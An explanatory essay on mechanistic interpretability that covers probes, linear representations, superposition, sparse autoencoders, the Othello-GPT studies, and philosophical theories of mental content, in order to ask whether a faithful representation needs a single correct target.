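# What a neural network's features and probes represent, and whether a faithful representation needs a single correct target

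## What do researchers mean when they say a network represents a concept?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output, such as the next word or a label, through a long series of arithmetic operations. Engineers design the training procedure, but they do not write the resulting computation. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the outputs are good, without recording what any weight is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how a trained network gets from its inputs to its outputs.

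Researchers have reported a direction inside a language model that represents the Golden Gate Bridge, directions that represent whether a statement is true, and networks trained on the moves of a board game that represent the position on the board. Some of this work uses the word "represent" more loosely than the rest. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes a representation as an internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. In that sense, every intermediate state of a network is a representation, and the claim that a network represents its input is almost trivial. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reserve the word for a component inside a system whose function is to encode information about something outside it, and thereby to drive appropriate behaviour. Claims about truth or the Golden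 Gate Bridge need this stricter sense, because they identify a specific thing that the internal state is about.

### Activations and probes

Each layer of a network computes a list of numbers for each position in the input (in a language model, roughly each word). This list is called the activation and is usually written h. Each number belongs to one neuron, or unit. An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and in a large language model d is in the thousands. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream, and researchers often take activations from there.

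A probe is a small classifier that predicts a labelled concept from activations. A researcher collects inputs, labels each one for the concept (for example, French or not French), runs them through the network and records the activation h at a chosen layer. A linear probe multiplies each number in h by a weight from w, adds up the products and adds a constant b, which gives the score wᵀh + b. A positive score counts as "French". Training adjusts w and b so that the scores agree with the labels as often as possible, and leaves the network's own weights unchanged. Somebody has to define the concept well enough to label examples, so *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that a probe can find only what the researcher was already looking for. High accuracy on new examples shows that the activation carries enough information to predict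 the label, but it doesn't show whether the network uses that information.

### Concepts as directions

The success of linear probes across many models and concepts is part of the evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. Sharkey and colleagues say the hypothesis has two core claims, that the network combines concepts by adding their directions and that a concept's intensity is the length of its contribution. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) write the additive version as an activation equal to a fixed baseline plus x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is a direction and each x is that direction's strength on a given input.

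A layer with only two neurons is enough to show how this works. Set the baseline to zero, let the direction (0.8, 0.6) stand for a text's being in French, and let (−0.6, 0.8) stand for its being about sport. A French match report might have French at strength 2 and sport at strength 1:

2 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 1.2) + (−0.6, 0.8) = (1, 2)

Projecting the activation (1, 2) onto the French direction recovers the strength of French: 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2. A probe with weights (0.8, 0.6) and constant −1 gives the text a score of 2 − 1 = 1 and correctly classifies it as French. Neither neuron alone is enough to identify the language, since the value of each depends on both language and topic. The probe's weights match the French direction here only because the two directions have length one and are at right angles. In general, the best weights for reading out a concept differ from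 the concept's direction.

The hypothesis has a strong version, in which every concept has such a direction, and a weak version, in which only some do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, find good support for the weak version and substantial counterevidence to the strong one. Days of the week are a well-known exception. Some language models arrange them in a circle, which takes two dimensions, so no single direction represents them.

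A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks encode many more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles. Because these directions overlap, the features interfere with one another. Suppose we add a third direction to the example, (0, 1), for cookery. A plain English recipe then produces the activation (0, 1), and the readout for French is 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, although the recipe contains no French. The probe's constant of −1 prevents a false positive in this case. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions that overlap far less than these do, and if only a few concepts occur in any one input, the total interference is usually small. Superposition would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.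 Barez and colleagues caution that it remains a hypothesis for large language models, partly because such neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

The recipe raises a second difficulty. Its activation, (0, 1), is one unit of cookery. It is also exactly 0.6 units of French plus 0.8 units of sport, and arithmetic does not favour either description. Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, choose between such descriptions by preferring the one with less total activity. An SAE is a small network that a researcher trains on a large stock of activations. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list z of activity levels, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each level by a learned direction and adds up the results to give a reconstruction ĥ. Each entry in the list, with its direction and its level of activity, is a latent. In the standard version, training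 minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sum of the activity levels multiplied by a number λ that the researcher picks. For the recipe, both descriptions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the penalty is λ × 1 for "one unit of cookery" and λ × 1.4 for "French plus sport", so the method chooses the cookery description. Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the few largest levels. In either case, the preference for few active latents is the researcher's assumption, and nothing in the pair (0, 1) confirms it.

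To label a latent, a person or another language model reads the texts on which it is most active and looks for what they share. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a latent that is active on passages about Constantinople, Byzantine art and, in French and Spanish, the eastern Roman empire, so its label is "Byzantine Empire". Reconstruction works less well. Sharkey and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents. GPT-4's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the reconstructions had left out much of what GPT-4 was using.

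### Vehicle and content

Researchers began to call an entry in an SAE's list a "latent" because "feature" already had too many meanings. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* quotes the field's founding papers to show that the confusion began there. In their 2020 paper on circuits, Olah and colleagues write that "Features are connected by weights", where features are parts of the network, but they also mention neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", where features are parts of the photograph. In the 2022 paper that set out superposition, Elhage and colleagues mostly use "feature" to mean a property of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but sometimes use it to mean a direction in activation space.

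Later writers have not settled on one meaning of "feature". Barez and colleagues use it for a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects behaviour related to that concept. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses it for a pattern in the input and calls the internal direction a "feature vector". Peng and colleagues use it for a single number. Even among people who agree that features are internal, some mean neurons, some mean directions and some mean the nodes of a circuit. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes this variation to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

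Philosophers of mind commonly distinguish between the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state that does the representing, and its content, which is what the state represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicles, and the content is the layout of the land as the lines show it. In the two-neuron example, the vehicle is activity along (0.8, 0.6), and the content is that the text is in French. It is clearest to call the vehicle a "feature" and the property it is said to track a "concept".

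This distinction matters because questions about vehicles and questions about content call for different evidence. A researcher may establish that a network uses the direction (0.8, 0.6), and show how changing its strength affects the output, but still not know whether the direction stands for French or for the presence of accented letters, because the two occur together in almost all the texts that anyone is likely to test. Philosophers have several rival theories of content to explain what makes a vehicle stand for one and not the other.

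### Faithful to the network, faithful to the world

The distinction also shows that "faithful" can mean two things. Interpretability researchers normally call an explanation faithful to the model if it matches what the network computes, including what happens when someone intervenes on the network. But a representation can also be faithful or unfaithful to its target, the thing it is about and is judged against. For example, whether a map is faithful to the land doesn't depend on whether anyone has correctly explained how it was printed.

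Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, list faithfulness and correctness as separate requirements on a method of interpretation. An interpretation is faithful if it captures the network's internal mechanism, and correct if its structure matches the structure of reality. They call the network itself accurate if its behaviour matches reality. Their method treats each neuron as a reason for or against propositions such as "this image shows a 3", and calculates the strength of that reason from the neuron's activations on a sample of inputs.

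Hornischer and Leitgeb tested both requirements on LeNet, a small classic network that classifies handwritten digits. For faithfulness, they took images of a given digit, found the 20 neurons in a hidden layer that counted most strongly against that digit, and pushed those neurons' activations far in the opposite direction. For every digit except 1, this always stopped the network from predicting that digit. Making the network predict a chosen digit worked only about 60% of the time for most digits. For correctness, they checked whether images that produce similar activations also have the same label. They did in the hidden layer, where the images formed a separate cluster for each digit, but not in an early layer. When Hornischer and Leitgeb retrained the network to give it stronger reasons, success at forcing a chosen digit rose to between 60% and 80% for all ten digits, but correctness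 improved only marginally. So one measure can improve without much change in the other, but this single case is weak evidence because the network already classified more than 99% of test images correctly, which left little room for correctness to rise.

An explanation can be faithful to a model even when the model's representation is wrong about the text. Suppose an English restaurant review contains so many French dish names that the model's French direction becomes strong enough for later layers to continue the text in French. The explanation that this direction represents French, and that later layers use it to choose a language, is faithful to the model because it predicts both the output and the effect of turning the direction down. But the state it describes misrepresents the text as French, which is different from representing nothing at all. The reverse can also happen. Sharkey and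 colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms. An explanation in which it adds and carries digits as a schoolchild does would describe arithmetic correctly but not how the network does it.

Researchers usually score a probe against labels that describe the world. On the restaurant review, a probe that reads the network's state perfectly will output "French" and be marked wrong. Unless researchers separate the two kinds of faithfulness, the network's mistake will look like a fault in the probe.

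### Canonical targets and canonical decompositions

Scoring against labels assumes that the labels are the right standard. A canonical target is the single correct thing to represent, fixed before the inquiry and independent of the inquirer's method and purpose. Some work assumes such targets exist. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* notes that causal representation learning, a neighbouring field, presupposes true underlying factors that generate the data. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) defines a concept as a hidden variable, such as tense or sentiment, in the process that produces text. If that is right, what each concept is has been settled before anyone examines a network.

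A canonical decomposition is a single privileged way of dividing a network's activations into features. Sharkey and colleagues use an old metaphor for finding one when they ask how best to carve a network "at its joints". Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one right way to do this. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without supposing that one of these levels is the true one. Williams and colleagues think that a decomposition of a network is likewise a tool, and that the choice of tool depends on what the researcher wants to explain or control. There is also a more technical reason for doubt. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that the features SAEs find are not a unique decomposition of a network's activity. Barez and colleagues leave open whether researchers should expect a unique description at all.

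These doubts do not carry over to targets. The activation (0, 1) splits equally well into cookery alone or into French and sport, but the recipe is in English however the activation is divided. A canonical target can therefore exist without a canonical decomposition. *Concept Component Analysis* connects the two by arguing that training on next-word prediction makes a network's activations approximate a linear mixture of quantities tied to the hidden variables. That connection requires assumptions about training, because the existence of the hidden variables is not enough to establish it.

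The lack of a canonical target also doesn't rule out a canonical decomposition. Hornischer and Leitgeb mention in passing a writer who means a 1 but writes something that looks like a 7. Suppose everyone agrees on how to divide a digit classifier into features, and one feature is active on this image and leads to the answer "7". That feature is right if the target is the shape on the page, but wrong if the target is the digit the writer meant. A handwriting teacher might care about the shape and a postal service about the intended digit, and agreeing on the network's features doesn't settle which target to use.

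Uncertainty about which concepts there are doesn't necessarily make the list of features uncertain. It does if, like Barez and colleagues, we define a feature by its association with a concept. But researchers can also pick out features by their sparsity or by their causal role in the computation, and either criterion might single out one decomposition while leaving open what its parts represent.

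The main question is whether a representation can be faithful only if there is a single correct target for it to match. If so, the claim that a direction faithfully represents truth or sentiment fails wherever there is no such target, however well the probe performs. If not, something else has to separate faithful representations from unfaithful ones, because almost any internal state could meet a standard chosen after seeing the result. Mathematicians use "faithful" in a different sense, for representations that keep distinct elements distinct, but they also have to say what a representation is a representation of.

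## What does a probe's success show?

Probe accuracy is the most common evidence that a network represents a concept, but it isn't enough on its own. A researcher also needs reasons to think that the probe didn't compute the label itself, that the label wasn't already easy to predict from the input, that the network uses the information the probe found, and that it uses this concept rather than another that usually occurs with it. Some philosophers, including Jacqueline Harding, add that the network's internal state must be able to misrepresent.

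### Information and access

A network computes its activations from its input, and no computation can add information about the input. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, drew out what this means for probes. Let T be a label such as a word's part of speech, S the sentence, and R the activations that a network computes from it. H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. The information that the activations carry about the label is the difference:

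I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

By the data-processing inequality, a network's activations R can't carry more information about a property T than the sentence S does: I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from the activations, so the two amounts are equal. A perfect probe would therefore do equally well on any network that keeps sentences distinct, even an untrained one, and its accuracy would depend on the language rather than the network.

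This result concerns a reader who already knows which label goes with each input, and who can therefore give the latitude from the name "Eiffel Tower" alone. A real probe starts without that information, but the network may have acquired it in training. If a simple probe recovers the latitude from an activation, the network has encoded the latitude in a form that such a probe can use. The probe's accuracy therefore measures how accessible the information is.

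Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a language model whose activations depend on context, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers. The uncertainty about an English word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. BERT's activations reduced it to 0.23 bits and fastText's lists reduced it to 0.39, so context removed only another 0.16 bits. In six of the eleven languages they tested, BERT did no better than fastText. The theorem rules out a real disadvantage for BERT, so those results must come from training probes on limited data. Pimentel and colleagues recommend that researchers study how easily probes can extract information, but they don't offer a way to measure this.

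How easily information can be extracted from an activation depends on what is extracting it. One reason to use a linear probe, as most researchers do, is that the network's next layer also begins by multiplying the activation by a matrix of weights, so its neurons can easily pick up whatever a linear probe can.

### What a linear probe can fit by itself

A linear probe is simple, but in a space with thousands of dimensions it can fit a great deal. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted the ways of assigning two labels to N points that a linear classifier can reproduce without error. For a classifier with no constant term, and points in general position (meaning that any d of them are linearly independent), the number is

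2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Two points in two dimensions give 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, which is every possible labelling. Four points give 2 × (1 + 3) = 8, which is half of the 16 possible labellings. The same holds in any number of dimensions: the classifier can fit every labelling of up to d points and exactly half the labellings of 2d points. A constant term acts like one extra dimension.

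Activations in the language model Llama 3.1 8B have d = 4,096 dimensions. If a researcher labels 4,096 sentences by tossing a coin, a linear probe can fit every label. With 8,192 sentences, it can fit half of all possible labellings, and with 9,000, fewer than one in 10¹⁷. Perfect accuracy on a few thousand training sentences is therefore no evidence that the activations are related to the labels.

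This is why researchers test probes on examples kept out of training. Labels assigned by coin toss to the training sentences don't help predict the labels of new ones, so a probe that has only fitted those tosses falls to 50%. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) reports this check for probes on several language models, including a probe for the concept of ambition. With random labels, accuracy dropped to about 50% at every layer. With the real labels, the ambition probe on Llama-3-8B stayed above 75% even when it had only 40 parameters.

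### Control tasks and floors

Testing a probe on held-out data will not reveal a shortcut that works equally well on new examples. For instance, a part-of-speech probe could identify each word and look up the tag it had in training, since most words in new sentences also appeared in the training data. To measure how well a probe can do this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomly assigned each distinct word one of 45 tags, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

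They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the larger one could have achieved nearly all of its accuracy by memorising. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), possibly because words are easier to identify in the first.

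Pimentel and colleagues soon objected to control tasks, asking why a probe should lose credit for memorising when learning a language involves a great deal of memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. Its method scored 74.48% on such a control, although its other tests suggested that the method adds little of its own. The activations could contribute to this success, because they encode which word is present and each word determines its random tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed replacing accuracy with the length of the message needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This length also reflects the effort needed to learn the labels.

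Barez and colleagues still treat high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property, but researchers now design the control to rule out the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether inserting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to the right answer. Early states lead to the right answer more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperform this control.

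Another approach is to ask how well someone could predict the label without the network. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls this score the floor, and calls the best score that the full input allows the ceiling. The useful figure is the fraction of the gap that the probe closes:

(probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to published probes for place, truth, an Othello board and users' personal attributes. For places around the world, spelling alone explained 61% of the variation in location, and a probe on the largest Llama-2 model explained 91%. With 61% as the floor and 100% as the ceiling, the probe closed (0.91 − 0.61) ÷ (1 − 0.61) = 77% of the gap. For places in New York City, the floor was 33% and the same model's probe scored 36%, a difference within the margin of error. Probes for users' age, gender, education and social status scored 94–98%, but a classifier using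 only the conversation's words scored 92–98%. The conversations were role-play written to reveal those attributes, so the probes' accuracy can't show whether the model represents them.

### Removing the information

A network may not use a piece of information to produce its output, even if that information is accessible and absent from the surface of the text. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted what a probe finds to test whether the network uses it. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's activations, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated both steps on what was left until no classifier could beat guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to the layer that predicts words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

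| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, intact | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
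| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe identified the start of a phrase from BERT's representations with 85.1% accuracy, but removing that information didn't harm word prediction. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the effect of removal. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries at an earlier stage, so the result shows only that the final word-prediction step doesn't need them.

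The part-of-speech results are convincing because removing random directions did far less damage than removing part-of-speech information. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker, because deleting them meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many random directions was nearly as harmful. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the test with the target word hidden, as in BERT's training, the two kinds of removal did equal damage.

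Abhinav Kumar, Chenhao Tan and Amit Sharma argued in 2022 that a probe may rely on properties that merely correlate with the concept, so deleting the probe's directions may delete those properties too. Many researchers now change a concept's value instead of deleting it, and check whether the output changes as the new value requires.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

The board game Othello provided an early test of that kind. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. When a new disc traps a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a square.

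In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares, with no board, colours or rules. The trained network's preferred next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

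Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty. The best linear probe was wrong on 20.4% of squares, only slightly better than the 26.7% error of a linear probe on an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%, while the same kind of probe on the untrained network never had an error below 25%. They concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly. To test whether the network uses this representation, they adjusted its activations until the probe classified one square as a different colour, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of wrong or missing moves was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

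Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe was then enough to decode the board state.

| Labels | Probe | Lowest error, Li and colleagues | Lowest error, Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 20.4% | 25.0% |
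| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | not tested | 0.4% |

Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on how the discs are labelled. Let m be 1 for a disc labelled "mine", meaning it belongs to the player about to move, and −1 for one labelled "yours". Let p be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black exactly when m × p = 1. Suppose the network stores m and p along separate directions. To identify black discs, a linear probe needs a score am + bp + c that is positive for black and negative for white. The score must be positive when m and p are both 1 and when they are both −1, and adding those two conditions gives c > 0. It must be negative in the two mixed cases, which gives c < 0. No linear probe can satisfy both, but a probe with a hidden layer can multiply m and p.

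Garg used as a floor a classifier that was given who had placed each disc but ignored every colour change. It was wrong on 20% of squares. The linear black-or-white probe was wrong on 26%, so its accuracy was no evidence that the network had computed the colour changes. By contrast, the linear mine-or-yours probe closed 92% of the gap between its floor and perfect accuracy.

Nanda and colleagues certainly chose to try the second vocabulary, but whether they also discovered it is an open question. They warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They also doubt that being linear settles the matter, and write that what counts as the natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder." For example, a network that calculates gravity might have a neuron whose activity is the square of the distance between two objects. The network would then represent distance nonlinearly but squared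 distance linearly, and the law of gravity uses squared distance.

The researchers chose the labels "mine" and "yours", but they didn't control how well those labels would work, and some of the evidence for them doesn't depend on probe accuracy. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations changed a square's owner and left an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted moves, compared with 2.72 without the change. Some of the network's attention heads, which carry information from one move to another, attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, as one would expect if the network builds the board from "mine" and "yours". The labels were a hypothesis, and the network's behaviour supported them over the alternative, at least if the question is what later layers can read linearly.

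Nanda and colleagues also found directions for whether the latest move had flipped a disc, and subtracting them changed the predicted moves. Late in the game, the network often computed legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board could be decoded, perhaps because a simpler rule is enough when few squares are empty. The broader claim that networks learn the board has held up. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models trained on Othello learned similar board features.

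If anything is a canonical target, the position on an Othello board is, since the rules fix it before anyone trains a probe. But a probe can label the pieces by color ("black") or by player ("mine"). These labels are equally faithful to the board, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one into the other. They differ in how well they match the network's computation.

### Telling one concept from another

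A direction can affect the output and still represent a concept other than the labelled one. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied this in three language models doing two-digit arithmetic. In 23 × 17 = 391, the final digit, 1, follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the final digit might be detecting the 21. The researchers looked for geometric shapes, such as helices, that the activations form as a concept's value changes. They then removed the directions of related concepts they had listed in advance. If the evidence for a shape grew stronger, they attributed the shape to the concept itself. Otherwise, they classed it as inherited from the related concepts.

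Shapes were owned in only 19% of 1,330 cases. Owned and inherited shapes affected the output about equally often, so an intervention that works doesn't show which concept it changed. Only 46 cases passed all four tests for decodability, shape, ownership and causal use. That count is probably too low. A final digit is a function of the 21, so the ownership test is likely to classify its shape as inherited even if the network also uses the digit in its own right. The results also depend on which related concepts the researchers listed.

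Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, wrote a grammar that generates sentences with a known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They could control how often any two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and compared linear probes with several kinds of SAE.

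The first measures were correlational. One is the average correlation between each concept and the latent that best tracks it. Probes did much better than SAEs on this measure until the correlation between the two concepts in the training data reached about 0.9. Others test whether each latent predicts only one concept, and whether each concept depends on only one latent. SAEs did well on the first of these tests, so most latents looked specific to one concept. They did badly on the second, because it generally took about ten latents to predict a concept as well as possible.

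Mueller and colleagues then set the SAE latent that best tracked each concept to five times its highest normal activity, and measured the change in every concept with probes on the final layer. Their steering selectivity score divides the effect on the intended concept by the total effect on the others. If steering shifts sentiment by 2 units and the other concepts by 4 in total, the score is 0.5. The average for most SAEs was between 0.25 and 0.67, and the best reached 0.84, so the combined side effects were typically larger than the intended effect. Some individual latents did much better. The test used a strong intervention on four simple concepts in artificial sentences, so the exact scores may not carry over to ordinary use. But the lack of a correct target can't explain the poor scores, because the grammar had fixed the right answers in advance.

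Steering a single latent changed several concepts, and interference between latents doesn't explain this either. When Mueller and colleagues steered two latents at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so neither latent was interfering with the other.

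## What makes an internal state about one thing and not another?

Suppose an image classifier has a direction that is active on photographs of dogs, and later layers use it to choose the label "dog". The direction is also active on a few photographs of horses in poor light. It may represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it may represent "dogs or badly lit horses" and never be wrong. Probes and interventions can show when the direction is active and how later layers use it, but a researcher needs a theory of content to choose between these two interpretations. Philosophers have mostly developed such theories for brains. They usually try to explain content by causes, correlations and history, without relying on an interpreter who already knows what the state means.

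### Information and the disjunction problem

The simplest proposal is that a state represents whatever it carries information about. The philosopher Fred Dretske worked out a strict version in 1981. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, he held that a state R indicates a condition C if, under certain background conditions, the probability of C given R is one. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door if only visitors ring doorbells in Dretske's neighbourhood, but not if people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels ring them.

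Suppose the classifier's direction is active on 1,000 photographs, of which 980 show dogs and 20 show badly lit horses. Given that the direction is active, the probability of a dog is 0.98, so the direction doesn't indicate dogs in Dretske's sense, which requires a probability of 1. The probability of "a dog or a badly lit horse" is 1. If we lower the required probability to 0.95, the direction indicates dogs, but it also indicates "a dog or a badly lit horse", which still has the higher probability. Picking the concept that correlates best with the direction doesn't help either. If the direction is active on every dog and every badly lit horse in the collection, the longer description correlates with it perfectly.

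Anyone can turn an apparent error into a correct representation by adding its cause to the list of things that the state represents. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. As *The Concept of Representation in ML* explains, he also pointed out that a dog is only one link in a causal chain that includes the light reflected from the dog and the image on the retina. The light and the image correlate with the internal state at least as well as the dog does, so correlation gives no reason to say that the state is about the dog rather than either of them.

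Fodor's own solution relied on how some causes depend on others. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, illustrate it with a mule painted to look like a zebra. The mule can make a person think "zebra" only because zebras do, so the thought is about zebras. In the classifier, horses might activate the direction only because dogs do. If so, a network that learned to cope with poor light would stop responding to horses but still respond to dogs, while one that stopped responding to dogs would also stop responding to horses. The theory needs some limit on which changes to consider, since damage to a network could produce almost any pattern of responses. Fodor required the perceiver to be "intact". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means that the perceiver's systems are working properly, which seems to depend on what those systems are for.

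### Functions and the frog

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. On the account of function that most of these philosophers use, pumping is the heart's function because it helped ancestral animals survive, which explains why animals have hearts now. A heart that has stopped still has that function. Theories that tie content to function, known as teleosemantics, use this difference between what a thing does and what it is for to explain how a representation can be wrong.

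Dretske adopted this approach in 1986, proposing that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. But he noticed a difficulty with certain ocean bacteria, which contain tiny magnets that draw them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. A bar magnet can lead them upwards to their deaths. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the local magnetic field. Dretske suggested that only a creature able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing can represent that thing and not the signals it relies on. Barry Loewer replied that the list of signals is still complete once the creature dies and stops learning.

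The standard test case is the frog, which darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In the wild, that is often an insect it can eat. Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of teleosemantics, looks at the system that uses the frog's visual state to catch prey. The state helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so Millikan takes its content to be "frog food". Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces the state. A frog's eyes and brain respond to size, darkness and movement but can't respond to nutritional value, so natural selection can't have favoured them for detecting it. Neander therefore takes the content to be roughly "something small, dark and moving".

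Suppose a frog snaps at a piece of moving cardboard. Millikan's theory implies that the frog's visual state is wrong, while Neander's implies that the state is right, even though the cardboard isn't food. Neander's theory still allows for other errors, such as when frogs with a damaged thalamus try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

Each theory has awkward consequences. An infected fly doesn't help a frog, and neither does a fly with a crow standing next to it, so Millikan's critics say that on her theory the content of the frog's state should become "food that is not infected, with no crow nearby", and so on. Paul Pietroski imagined animals called kimu, which have a mutation that makes seeing red pleasant. They climb a hill each morning to enjoy the red sunrise, and this happens to keep them away from snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. On Millikan's theory the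 pleasant state means "fewer snorf this way", even if no living kimu has ever seen a snorf and all of them would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. On Neander's theory the state means "red", which is more natural, but her theory applies only to perception. Tomorrow can't cause a thought about tomorrow, so concepts like that need some other explanation.

Fodor argued that natural selection can't settle whether a frog's internal state represents "fly" or "small, dark, moving thing" if the two always go together in the frog's habitat. The usual reply is that only a property that contributed to survival counts, which is why hearts are for pumping blood and not for making noise. This doesn't settle the frog's case, because detecting something small and dark enabled frogs to catch flies, and the nutrients in the flies kept them alive, so both contributed.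 *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes a consensus that none of the many proposed solutions is convincing. Frances Egan, in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, similarly complains that no information theory or function theory picks out contents as precise as the ones we usually attribute to minds.

Some of this disagreement may be about what we want content to explain. Neander wants contents that help scientists explain how a frog's visual system works. Carolyn Price, who defends Millikan's view of the kimu, wants contents that make sense of an animal's behaviour. If both aims are legitimate, even a complete history of frogs wouldn't single out one target. It would still rule out most candidates, including "large and motionless".

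### Swampman and learning

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person. The copy, Swampman, would behave exactly as the person would, but if content depends on a history of selection, none of his internal states would be about anything. Similarly, if randomly chosen weights happened to match a trained classifier's, every probe and intervention would give the same result on both networks, but on this view only the trained network's states would have content. Rosa Cao notes that theories based on history fit poorly with many people's intuitions about Swampman and with the practice of cognitive scientists, who attribute representations freely.

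A trained network has no evolutionary history, but Nicholas Shea's account, varitel semantics, allows other kinds of history to determine what a state represents. Shea starts from a task function, an outcome that a system produces robustly and that some process has stabilised. Natural selection can stabilise an outcome, and so can learning from feedback. A state represents a condition if it carries information about that condition and this information helps explain how the system performs its task. Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but says they gain it as Swampman interacts with the world and learns from success and failure.

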